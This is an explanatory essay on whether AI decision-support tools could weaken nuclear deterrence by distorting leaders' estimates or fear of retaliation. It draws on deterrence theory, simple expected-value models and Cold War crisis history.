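# Could AI weaken the fear that restrains leaders with nuclear weapons?

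## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Many strategists credit part of that record to nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making potential attackers expect to lose more than they would gain. They think leaders have been careful because they understood what the weapons do and feared retaliation. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence for analysis and planning, and some writers worry that it could weaken this restraint by dulling leaders' sense of danger or misleading them about what their own forces can achieve. Others think the same tools could leave leaders better informed, or more afraid, and fear can also push a state towards war.

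The essay *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes a fictional crisis in which a president asks her advisers for options after the enemy raises the readiness of its nuclear forces. An AI system recommends detonating a tactical nuclear weapon, one built for limited use in a theatre of war, beneath the surface as a demonstration. It puts the strike's projected effectiveness at 73.7 percent, the risk of escalation at 14.2 percent and civilian deaths at zero.

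At least one serious proposal comes close to it. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the US Department of War should build models of Chinese decision-making and consult them in a conflict. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, would give such a model profiles of individual Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. In his hypothetical example, the United States has destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 percent that it does nothing, 10 percent that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon and 2 percent that it strikes Hawaii with one. In a second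 use, a commander ordered to respond to a Chinese nuclear strike has the model rank the options by how likely each is to end the war and how likely each is to provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

Peters made up the percentages, and he wants the model to be only one input to a human decision. But the last two figures add up to a 12 percent chance of a nuclear weapon landing on American territory. One leader might find that appalling, while another might see better than seven-to-one odds of avoiding it. The worry about AI and nuclear restraint is largely about which of these reactions a tool encourages and whether the number is credible.

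### The claim in four steps

Written out as an argument, the claim is this:

1. Leaders roughly understand what nuclear weapons do and that retaliation is likely.
2. This understanding, and the fear it produces, restrains them.
3. AI tools can change the understanding or the fear.
4. The change reaches the decision.

Celeo Ramirez gives perhaps the plainest published version of the claim in a blog post for *The Times of Israel*. Ramirez writes that leaders act under fear of retaliation, national destruction and their own deaths, and that a machine can have an effect just by shaping the information around them. The post illustrates the claim but offers little evidence for it.

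The claim holds only if all four steps do. If leaders never understood much about what the weapons do, an AI tool has little understanding to weaken, and it might even teach them something. If they did understand but held back for other reasons, such as having no cause worth a war, then losing their fear would matter less than the claim implies. And a tool could change a leader's view without changing the outcome, if a sceptical adviser or a rival agency's estimate persuaded the leader to hold back before the order went out.

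The word "can" in step 3 is also ambiguous. If it means only that an effect is possible, the step is true but uninteresting, because almost any source of information can change a belief. The claim matters only if AI tools would lower understanding or fear often enough, and far enough, to add to what briefers, maps and war games already do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) takes the danger seriously and warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information before them. But Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, allows that some of the incremental effects might not differ in substance from those before AI.

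The steps alone also don't determine whether AI would weaken or strengthen restraint. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay of the London defence institute expects AI mainly to affect how people think about escalation, and he thinks the effect could be good. Nuclear strategy is based on a handful of crises and some limited war games. A staff that could simulate a great many crises might learn where escalation tends to get out of control and which assumptions fail. Keay blames the worst catastrophes in strategy on overconfidence in simple models of how a war will go. The critics fear much the same overconfidence from AI, and the two sides disagree about whether AI would increase or reduce it.

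Another doubt is whether understanding leads to restraint. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* calls deterrence theory's assumptions about human psychology "dubious at best and demonstrably empirically false at worst", and singles out the belief that leaders are rational. If the paper is right, step 2 was always less secure than the theory suggested. The claim about AI could still be true, because even a small effect may be enough to overcome a restraint that is already weak.

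### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence depends on the harm a potential attacker expects to suffer in return, even if the actual harm would be different. A tool that changes those expectations could therefore matter even if it changes nothing else. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who concluded in 1946 that armed forces had existed to win wars, but that their chief purpose from then on had to be to avert them.

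The harm a leader expects from attacking depends on whether the victim could still hit back. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and could be used in reply. Submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land survive best because they are hard to find. According to *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, Albert Wohlstetter made the distinction between first and second strikes influential in the 1950s.

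A disarming strike is a first attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. It has to destroy nearly all of them, since a few surviving weapons could still destroy cities. A leader who trusts an estimate that such a strike would work loses the main reason to fear retaliation, but if the estimate is wrong, the enemy will still retaliate.

The nuclear taboo is the shared sense that using nuclear weapons is wrong or unthinkable, whatever the military gain. Unlike deterrence, it would restrain a leader even from striking an enemy who could not retaliate. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a leader who does not strike may be afraid, ashamed, or both. The claim is mainly about fear, but a tool that lists and scores a nuclear strike alongside a dozen other options might also weaken the sense that such a strike should not be considered at all.

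### What a tool could alter

A little arithmetic helps to separate the ways in which advice could weaken restraint. Let *G* be what a leader expects to gain from a strike, *p* the chance of nuclear retaliation as the leader believes it to be, and *D* the damage the leader expects if it comes. In the simplest version of deterrence the leader holds back when

*p* × *D* > *G*.

Suppose a leader values the gain from attacking at 10 and the damage from retaliation at 100. The leader is then deterred by any believed chance of retaliation above 10 percent. A leader who believes the chance is 12 percent holds back, but a tool that lowers that estimate to 8 percent removes the deterrent. So does a tool that leaves the estimate at 12 percent but persuades the leader that the damage would be only 80, because 12 percent of 80 is 9.6, less than the gain of 10.

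Now suppose the leader puts the damage at 10,000, because it means the end of the country. The leader is then deterred by any believed chance of retaliation above 0.1 percent, so a tool that lowered the estimate from 12 percent to 8 would not weaken deterrence enough to change the decision. How worrying the claim is therefore depends a good deal on how leaders value the loss, and on whether they imagine retaliation as part of a limited exchange or as national destruction.

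A model can make a leader think retaliation is less likely in two ways. It may forecast that the enemy will choose not to retaliate, as Peters's imagined model mostly does, or it may calculate that the enemy will be unable to, because a disarming strike will have destroyed its weapons. A leader may also expect less damage from retaliation if an analysis predicts that it would hit one distant base, or that missile defences would stop most of what the enemy launched.

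The formula has no term for how strongly the leader feels either of these. Two leaders can accept the same 12 percent and the same casualty forecast, and one can be much more afraid than the other. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI systems could amplify human blind spots in a crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information. One of the blind spots that interest Paul Slovic, a psychologist, is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to grow with the number of deaths. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin attribute the problem to the fast, intuitive reactions that helped early humans survive and that still dominate human thinking.

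The distinction matters because the errors need different remedies. Analysts can, at least in principle, use better intelligence to challenge an estimate of the enemy's surviving submarines. But new facts won't correct a leader who already has the right numbers and feels nothing about them. Belief and feeling can also move in opposite directions, for example when a leader sees a vivid simulation of a burning city alongside a low estimate of the chance that it will burn.

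All three can rise as well as fall, and a rise is not always safe. A study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, points out that a state whose assessments suggest an imminent nuclear attack may see striking first as its best option. The leader's fear is then the motive for attacking. By contrast, Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, provided it does not raise false alarms.

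### Advice and automatic launch

Public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons often turns on machines that launch missiles by themselves. The claim concerns something else.

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state watches over its nuclear weapons and orders or withholds their use. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and control systems. American doctrine lists planning, monitoring events and making decisions among the functions of command and control, so advice can enter the process long before anyone gives an order.

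Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War, is the closest known system to automatic launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reports disagreement about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would signal the General Staff and wait for an answer. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. The system used no AI. The national leader's fear could not restrain a launch at that point, because Perimeter was designed to work when the leadership was dead or cut off. Such systems are relevant to the claim only through what an enemy believes about them.

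A decision-support system, by contrast, gathers information, estimates outcomes or proposes options while a person decides. SIPRI sorts military systems of this kind by function into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. The fictional president's system performs all three functions. It shows that the enemy has raised its alert level, predicts a 14.2 percent risk of escalation and prescribes the strike.

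A large language model is an AI system that answers questions and reasons in words by predicting text, using patterns learned from enormous quantities of writing. It can be the part of a decision-support system that a leader or staff officer talks to. SIPRI warns that a system that converses easily may lead its operator to overestimate what it can do. Messmer adds that neural networks, the kind of software these models run on, do not show how they reach a result and may not reach the same one twice.

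In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The fictional president would satisfy that agreement, since she alone gives the order. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, and worries about commanders who receive menus of options from an algorithm while under pressure. SIPRI sees less risk in removing people than in losing the conditions they need to exercise judgement. Shanahan extends the point to tools outside the nuclear system, such as a language model that an intelligence analyst uses to draft an assessment. The leader who reads the assessment may not know that AI was involved.

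### What kind of evidence bears on which step

Steps 1 and 2 are about people, and scholars argued over them long before anyone thought of AI advisers. The historical record of briefings, letters and meetings is the best source on what leaders understood. It is harder to establish whether that understanding restrained them, because a crisis that ended peacefully could have done so for other reasons. Theorists such as Kenneth Waltz give reasons to expect restraint.

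Unlike historical cases, experiments can vary one thing at a time. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 participants in the United States, in which people opposed to nuclear weapons grew more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. This is good evidence that how a choice is presented can weaken an objection to nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about presidents, because no participant could order a strike or faced an enemy who could retaliate.

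Much of the case for step 3, that AI tools can change understanding or fear, is argument from how the tools work. There is also evidence from simulations, such as Kenneth Payne's at King's College London, in which language models play nuclear-armed rivals. These simulations help show what a tool might tell a leader, but not whether it would change the leader's mind. Testing that requires experiments in which people receive advice from a machine and then make a decision.

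The same experiments can provide evidence on step 4, whether the change reaches the decision, as can observing how armed forces use AI now. This step also depends on who can order a strike. SIPRI notes that in France, Russia and the United States the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require the agreement of a collective body. When the leader can decide alone, fewer people can stop a misleading estimate from affecting the decision.

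No public record describes a nuclear crisis in which an AI system advised the leader who had to decide. Horowitz says that AI's integration into the nuclear domain is at too early a stage to provide the evidence needed for an empirical assessment of its effect on strategic stability (roughly, the absence of pressure on either side to strike first). That may be changing. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems; a year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already under way. States also keep nuclear operations secret, as RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes, so a case could exist without outsiders knowing. For now, the evidence on step 4 has to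 come from experiments with volunteers and from the use of AI in conventional war.

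## Why fear of retaliation should restrain a leader, and when it should not

Bernard Brodie made an early case for nuclear deterrence soon after Hiroshima. In a text that Air & Space Forces Magazine carries, he reasoned that an aggressor who must fear retaliation will expect more physical destruction, even in victory, than any defeated nation had ever suffered. He considered whether an attacker could spare its people by starting to evacuate its own cities at the moment its bombs hit the enemy's. That would depend on how soon the enemy retaliated, and the attacker would still lose the industry in its cities.

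Hydrogen bombs then made retaliation far more destructive. According to the university lecture notes *Nuclear Deterrence*, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000 people with an explosion equal to 15,000 tons of TNT, and hydrogen bombs are free of the physical limits on that early design. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, considered the effect of hydrogen bombs on leaders in "To Cap the Volcano", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969. He complained that think-tank analysts could treat the loss of tens of millions of lives as acceptable, when real political leaders did not think that way. A leader in Washington or Moscow, he wrote, would see in advance that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city at home was a catastrophic blunder. Bombs on ten cities would be a disaster without precedent, and bombs on a hundred were beyond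 contemplation.

Bundy spoke as someone who had watched presidents decide, and he held to this view. The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons* reports that he told an audience in 1978 that both superpowers had understood restraint to be vital for survival. But he also said that the stakes in the Berlin and Cuban crises were not high enough for either side to consider using nuclear weapons. If he was right, those crises are weaker evidence of dread than they seem, because leaders with little to gain from using the weapons would have needed little fear to hold back.

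### Why rough knowledge might be enough

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz developed a theory of this caution in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), which argued, against most opinion, that the slow spread of the weapons could make war less likely. He first described how lightly states had gone to war without them. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War on scant information because they expected to win easily. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, though they believed their forces were about even. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with a plan that depended on a series of unlikely events. In Waltz's view, these governments did not have to be insane to go to war, because defeat seemed distant and the likely damage limited. A government facing nuclear weapons, he argued, would not be tempted to take such risks because it could not be sure of surviving.

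Waltz also held that leaders don't need good estimates to reach this conclusion. Once they are asking whether they would lose one city or two, or two cities or ten, "we stop thinking about running risks and start worrying about how to avoid them." If he is right, a tool that underestimated casualties by half would change very little.

But his argument depends on one estimate. He wrote that the number of cities at risk is at least the number of warheads the adversary can *deliver*, and he allowed that a breakthrough in missile defence would change that estimate. Albert Wohlstetter had made the same point two decades earlier in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, against a writer named Rovere who thought ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter replied that even modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten bombs tolerable. His main objection, though, was that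 the bombs would probably never arrive, even if the defender kept the bombers in strong shelters at ten separate places.

*Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), by six Harvard scholars, makes the case for caution with the image of a crystal ball, which Joseph Nye, one of the six, has used ever since. As Nye retells it in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), the leaders of August 1914 might have held back if a crystal ball had shown them 1918, with tens of millions dead, four empires destroyed and themselves off their thrones. Nuclear weapons work like that crystal ball, because everyone can see beforehand what a war would bring. The leaders in the story would be as ambitious and brave as before, but would hold back because they could foresee the result.

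A good simulation might restrain leaders in the same way, which is roughly Keay's hope for AI. But the crystal ball would have restrained the leaders of 1914 only because it showed the truth and they believed it. A simulation that showed a short war and a quick surrender would have confirmed what they already expected.

### Retaliation that nobody chooses

Strategists noticed early on that a threat to retaliate is not always believable. Suppose an attacker destroys a few military bases and leaves the victim's cities alone. If the victim's leader responds by destroying the attacker's cities, the attacker will destroy the victim's in turn. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the attacker may not believe it.

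In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered a way out that he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can deter its enemy if both sides know a crisis could get out of hand, even if the enemy doubts that the government would choose catastrophe. Schelling later compared the two sides to climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving nearer the edge, where someone might slip. Nye similarly distinguishes deterrence that rests on a deliberate threat from deterrence that comes from being in a situation where accidents can happen.

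Schelling's point applies to forecasting tools such as the model Peters proposes, which would mainly predict what Chinese leaders will choose to do. It might predict this well and still miss a false alarm, or a commander who has lost contact with the capital and assumes the worst. If the chance that the enemy decides to retaliate is 0.5 percent, the total chance of retaliation could therefore be higher.

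Robert Jervis drew the broadest conclusions, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once each side has a second-strike force, neither can protect itself by winning the war. War between the superpowers should therefore not occur, and crises should be rare. The outcome of any crisis should depend more on how much each side cares about the issue than on who has more missiles. Jervis did not think governments always saw this, and he criticised much of American strategy because it was based on the idea that a nuclear war could be won like any other. His theory is about what leaders ought to conclude from the facts, so it is compatible with some leaders getting the facts wrong.

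### The threshold

How wrong would they have to be? Take the simplest case, in which a leader either strikes or does nothing, and doing nothing leaves matters as they are. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation as the leader believes it to be, *G* the gain from a strike that goes unanswered and *L* the loss if retaliation comes. The leader strikes only if

(1 − *r*)*G* > *rL*,

which is the same as

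*r* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The simpler condition for restraint, *p* × *D* > *G*, assumes that the leader keeps the gain even after retaliation. Here retaliation wipes out the gain, but this change makes almost no difference when the loss is large.

Set *G* at 1 and *L* at 99. The threshold is then 1 percent. A leader who believes the chance of retaliation is 20 percent expects a strike to be worth 0.8 − 19.8 = −19, and holds back. If an analysis tool reports 0.5 percent and the leader believes it, the strike is worth about +0.5 and the choice reverses. Errors about damage work differently:

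| Believed chance of retaliation | Loss | Threshold | Expected value of striking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99 | 1% | −19 | hold back |
| 0.5% | 99 | 1% | +0.5 | strike |
| 20% | 49.5 | about 2% | −9.1 | hold back |
| 20% | 3 | 25% | +0.2 | strike |

Halving the expected damage raises the threshold only to about 2 percent, so a leader who believes there is a 20 percent chance of retaliation is still far above it and holds back. A tool that changed only the expected damage would have to bring the loss below 4, about a twenty-fifth of its original size, to reverse the choice. In this model, then, moderate errors about damage matter less than large errors about retaliation, which fits Waltz's claim once Wohlstetter's exception is included.

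The asymmetry arises because estimates of *r* are likely to be further off than estimates of *L*, even though the algebra treats the two almost alike. An analyst who decides that the enemy's submarines can be found may cut the believed chance of retaliation by a factor of forty in one afternoon. Persuading a president that the loss of several cities is a twenty-fifth as bad as it looked seems harder, though a confident forecast that retaliation would hit one remote base might do so. Near the threshold, even moderate errors can change the decision. For example, a leader who puts the chance of retaliation at 1.5 percent holds back when *L* is 99 but strikes when *L* is halved.

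The leader also has to trust the tool a great deal. Suppose the tool reports 0.5 percent, but the leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is badly wrong and the old figure of 20 percent is right. The blended estimate is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20, or nearly 1.5 percent. That is above the threshold, so the leader holds back. With these numbers, the report reverses the choice only if the leader is more than about 97 percent sure of it. Modest doubt about the tool therefore restores most of the protection, which is lost if the leader is falsely confident in it.

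In a real crisis, the chance of retaliation, *r*, may depend on the size of the gain, *G*. Waltz thought that the higher the stakes, and the closer a country comes to winning them, the more surely it invites retaliation. If he was right, a tool that estimated the enemy's response to a small attack and applied that estimate to a large one would understate the danger when a leader was most tempted to attack.

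The other complication is limited use. In a tactical strike, *L* is mostly the loss if the war spreads to cities, and *r* is mostly the chance that it spreads. The theorists of caution disagree about such strikes, and Waltz is among the less cautious. He thought that early use of very small warheads might stop escalation, and that de-escalation was likely if a state planned its nuclear strikes carefully and kept them to the battlefield. A leader could accept everything he wrote about cities and still approve the strike in *AI In The Line Of Fire*. Nye worries that small weapons look too usable while the danger of escalation remains. When American policy moved towards preparing for limited strikes on military bases in the 1970s, Drell and von Hippel (1976), in *Limited Nuclear War*, asked whether casualties would really be few and whether the war could stay limited. No country has ever fought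 such a war, so a tool would have no record on which to base its estimate of *r*.

### Restraint without fear

Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons. If it did, a nuclear state would use them whenever they offered some advantage against an enemy that could not retaliate. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that the United States has been in roughly that position several times, including in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991, and did not use them. She credits a norm against nuclear use that developed after 1945 and shaped which options American leaders thought they had.

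These cases are imperfect tests. North Vietnam had no bomb but had two nuclear-armed backers, so *r* was not zero, and in the Gulf the United States was winning without nuclear weapons, so *G* was small. There is also evidence that the norm developed over time. A review in The New York Review of Books of Bundy's history of nuclear decisions describes a climate in 1945 in which using the bomb on Japanese towns "seemed normal". The sense that nuclear weapons are different has since spread well beyond military planning. The Montreal Review's *Nuclear Counterintuition* notes that American presidents long put off visiting Hiroshima, though they have never hesitated to visit other major battlefields of the Second World War. It accepts that Cold War leaders feared reprisals but denies that the balance of power alone explains why they did not use the weapons.

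A crude way to add the taboo to the model is to subtract a cost, *T*, that the leader pays for striking whether or not retaliation comes:

(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL* − *T* > 0.

With the tool's figure of 0.5 percent, the strike was worth about half a unit, or half of what the leader hoped to gain. Any *T* above that is enough to prevent it, so even a weak taboo could prevent a mistaken strike that fear no longer prevents. Tannenwald makes a stronger claim, that a leader in the grip of a taboo never weighs the option at all. Either way, an AI tool's false estimate of the enemy's surviving forces is very dangerous if fear is what restrains leaders, but it may hardly matter if the taboo restrains them.

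### When fear favours striking first

Waiting has been safe so far, but it may not be in a bad crisis. Waltz strongly believed that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, but he saw an exception. If each of two countries could destroy most of the other's forces in a single surprise attack, both would have reason to attack "if only for fear that if one does not, the other will."

Let *q* be the chance, as the leader believes it to be, that the enemy will strike first if the leader waits, and *M* the loss from being struck. *M* is likely to be larger than *L*, because the enemy's whole force would arrive and not just the part that survived. Waiting is now worth −*qM*, and the leader prefers to strike when

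(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL* > −*qM*.

If *r* stays at 20 percent, *G* at 1 and *L* at 99, and *q* is 30 percent and *M* is 150, striking is still worth −19, but waiting is worth −45. The leader therefore strikes, despite believing there is a one-in-five chance of a ruinous reply.

This result is more robust than the earlier one. The leader who attacked on a reported 0.5 percent was taking a small gamble for a small gain, and a more cautious person with the same beliefs might have declined. Here striking carries a lower chance of catastrophe than waiting (20 percent against 30), and the catastrophe would be smaller (99 against 150), so caution gives the leader no reason to wait. A taboo would prevent the strike only if *T* exceeded 26, whereas half a unit was enough before.

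Fear of attack also changes how much the leader's other beliefs matter. Rearranged, the condition for striking becomes

*r* < (*G* + *qM*) / (*G* + *L*),

and the threshold that stood at 1 percent in calm times rises to 46 percent. An estimate of retaliation that would have been quite safe in an ordinary week could permit a strike in a crisis. Two things bring the leader back. If the enemy's second-strike force is so secure that *r* is 90 percent, striking is worth −89 and waiting is better. And if the leader comes to believe that *q* is 10 percent instead of 30, waiting is worth −15, which beats −19. Less fear of a surprise attack would then prevent the war.

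Strategists of the time took this seriously. Schelling wrote about the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to strike out of the same fear. A Hudson Institute paper quotes the institute's co-founder, Herman Kahn, on the dangers of a force that looks "trigger-happy". Kahn wrote that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed Moscow might strike if it thought an American attack was coming. He added that vulnerable American forces could increase this danger, both by tempting the Soviets to attack and by leading them to think the Americans would be tempted to attack first. In the model's terms, one side's vulnerability raises the other side's *q*.

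SIPRI had this situation in mind when it warned about assessments that suggest an imminent attack. An AI system raises *q* if it mistakes an enemy exercise for preparation for war, but if it correctly identifies the exercise, it lowers *q* and leaves the leader both less afraid and less dangerous. The effect of AI on restraint therefore depends on which fear it changes, because fear of retaliation favours waiting while fear of being hit first favours attack.

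Misreading may be especially likely between states that think differently about deterrence. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, uses the example of Russia, whose doctrine treats "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity, in peace and in war, that mixes military and non-military measures. The doctrine comes from a tradition that emphasizes pre-emption and early escalation. An AI system built on one country's assumptions could mistake the other's signal for the start of an attack, even while working as designed. Zatsepina concludes that AI would reduce stability under present conditions. She describes her argument as conceptual and makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI in its nuclear decisions.

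*Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* rejects the idea that fear of nuclear destruction can be a permanent basis for international order, and argues for building trust between nuclear-armed states. The model partly supports this, because trust would reduce *q* without making retaliation seem less likely. But trust would not help much against an enemy who really was about to attack.

### Leaders who don't calculate, and states that kept competing

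No president is known to have made a decision in a crisis by comparing numbers like −19 and −45. In Waltz's account, leaders stop calculating once cities are at stake, and in Bundy's, they recoil from a single bomb. For such leaders, *L* is so large that the threshold is practically zero, so a report that the chance is 0.5 percent should not change their minds. The danger would then be a tool that made them treat a small chance as no chance. It is hard to know how common such leaders are. Even Waltz did not treat the loss as boundless. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), he called it misguided to believe that a breakdown in deterrence would mean Armageddon.

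The model also has only one leader, with one set of beliefs. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan answers Waltz's "more may be better" with "more will be worse". Much of his case concerns military organisations, whose routines and interests can lead a state to do things a prudent leader would not choose.

More recent critics doubt that the nuclear revolution took hold even among the superpowers. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press ask why states kept competing so hard if secure retaliation had made the contest pointless. They answer that a second-strike force is difficult to build and can be lost, so states had reason to look for ways to destroy the enemy's weapons and protect their own. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green finds that American officials in the later Cold War pursued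 nuclear advantage because they did not trust the balance to stay stable.

Paul Nitze, who advised American governments on nuclear policy for decades, fits the description. In 1966, according to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he argued that American nuclear superiority was not destabilising because the Soviets were on the political offensive and the Americans were not. Ten years later, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, from the same book, he thought the danger now came from the Soviet side. He argued that the Soviets did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable, had planned their civil defence meticulously, and could now destroy America's land-based missiles while limiting the damage from its remaining submarines and bombers. In other words, Nitze feared that Moscow had found ways to lower both *L* and *r*.

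This is good evidence that officials did not take retaliation for granted, but much weaker evidence that they did not fear it. A government may spend heavily to escape its enemy's retaliation because it dreads it, and none of this competition ended in a strike. Nye reports that participants in the Cuban missile crisis, interviewed at Harvard on its twenty-fifth anniversary, said that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war had deterred Kennedy in 1962, despite massive American superiority. The critics' evidence still matters for the argument about AI, because if planners have always been looking for a way to lower *r*, they will be eager to consider any that a machine appears to find.

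The critics who go furthest deny that nuclear weapons have kept the peace at all. Carnegie Council's *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013) introduces Ward Wilson's argument that the record of nuclear deterrence contains more obvious failures than obvious successes. Fraser, writing for the British Academy, traces the faith in deterrence to a nineteenth-century belief that superweapons prevent wars. Fraser finds the same belief in Donald Trump's 2016 remark that he had always felt nobody would use nuclear weapons "because of the power". Nye thinks deterrence has helped, but concedes that the absence of nuclear war proves little. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, he imagined putting a "No Elephants" sign on his front door. There are no elephants in his house, but whether the sign kept them out depends on how likely they were to come in. Judging deterrence likewise requires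 finding out whether leaders ever wanted to strike, and what they thought would happen to their own countries if they did.

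## What Cold War leaders knew, and how calculation misled them

Declassified records and interviews show fairly well what advisers told Cold War leaders about nuclear war, and sometimes how the leaders reacted. They rarely show that the reaction changed a decision. A president who was appalled by a briefing and then avoided war might have avoided it anyway. Each leader's later behavior, when a rival was making demands, is more useful evidence.

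### How leaders reacted to what they learned

The popular account of Nikita Khrushchev's first nuclear briefing is second-hand, but historians have a document from about the same time. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway describes a report written in the spring of 1954 by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and other physicists. The report, which went to Khrushchev and his senior colleagues, warned that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Prime Minister Georgy Malenkov had just said in public that another world war would mean the end of civilisation, and Khrushchev attacked him for it while pushing him out of office. In 1956 Khrushchev himself told a party congress that war with the capitalist powers was no longer inevitable. Yet his government threatened Britain and France with rockets over Suez that year, and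 he later pressed the Western powers to leave Berlin. He seems to have concluded that nuclear war would be ruinous, and that nuclear threats were useful because the other side knew this too.

The record for John F. Kennedy is much fuller. On 20 July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, a secret committee of the National Security Council briefed him on the results of a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) includes a summary of the committee's report. In its scenario, the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, beginning with submarine-launched missiles against American bomber bases. The attack killed between 48 and 71 million Americans outright, and dangerous fallout covered between 45 and 71 percent of the nation's homes. A month after the attack, 67 million people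 were dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the briefing "an awesome experience". Kennedy said to him, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this meeting.

Advisers also told Kennedy not to look afraid. The American Prospect (1994) describes a meeting one week before the briefing about a paper by Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Acheson argued that only American readiness to fight a nuclear war would deter Khrushchev over Berlin. Five days after the briefing, Kennedy announced on television that he would defend West Berlin, enlarge the army and pay for fallout shelters. When East Germany closed the border in August, he did not try to reopen it by force. In September his aides worked out how a surprise attack on the small Soviet nuclear force might go, but he never ordered one. The death estimates did not make him give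 up Berlin, but he avoided any step that would have started the fighting.

The committee's later reports allow a better test, because its conclusions changed while Kennedy was president. In August 1962 it described two imaginary wars that grew out of a conflict in Vietnam. The Soviet Union struck first in one and the United States in the other. In both wars millions died on each side, but the committee found that the balance afterwards would favour the United States. In September 1963 it found no such advantage, even if the United States struck first, and Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". If his caution had depended on who would come out ahead, it should have been weaker in the autumn of 1962, when the committee had just told him that the United States would come out ahead.

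In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the sites, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade and wrote to Khrushchev on 22 October that no country could win a nuclear war. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Kennedy held off retaliating, and that evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev had already written to Kennedy comparing the crisis to a knotted rope that would only tighten if both men kept pulling. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (Khrushchev, 1962), written the same day, defended the settlement as a way to protect Cuba "from invasion and war".

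Kennedy showed this caution while badly misinformed. According to Unredacted (2010), a blog run by the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told him that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" in Cuba, when there were about 43,000 troops. Some of those troops were within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantanamo Bay and had nuclear cruise missiles that could have destroyed it in minutes. Any estimate of the risks of invading based on McNamara's figure would have been far too low. Kennedy was more careful than his information required, which supports Waltz's view that leaders can do without good estimates. It is also a reason to be wary of tools that encourage leaders to trust estimates.

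Knowing the facts could also have the opposite effect. At the 1963 meeting on the stalemate, the committee's director, General Leon Johnson, said that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Rusk disagreed, arguing that if both sides became sure that neither would use the weapons, one would be tempted to push the other beyond what it could tolerate.

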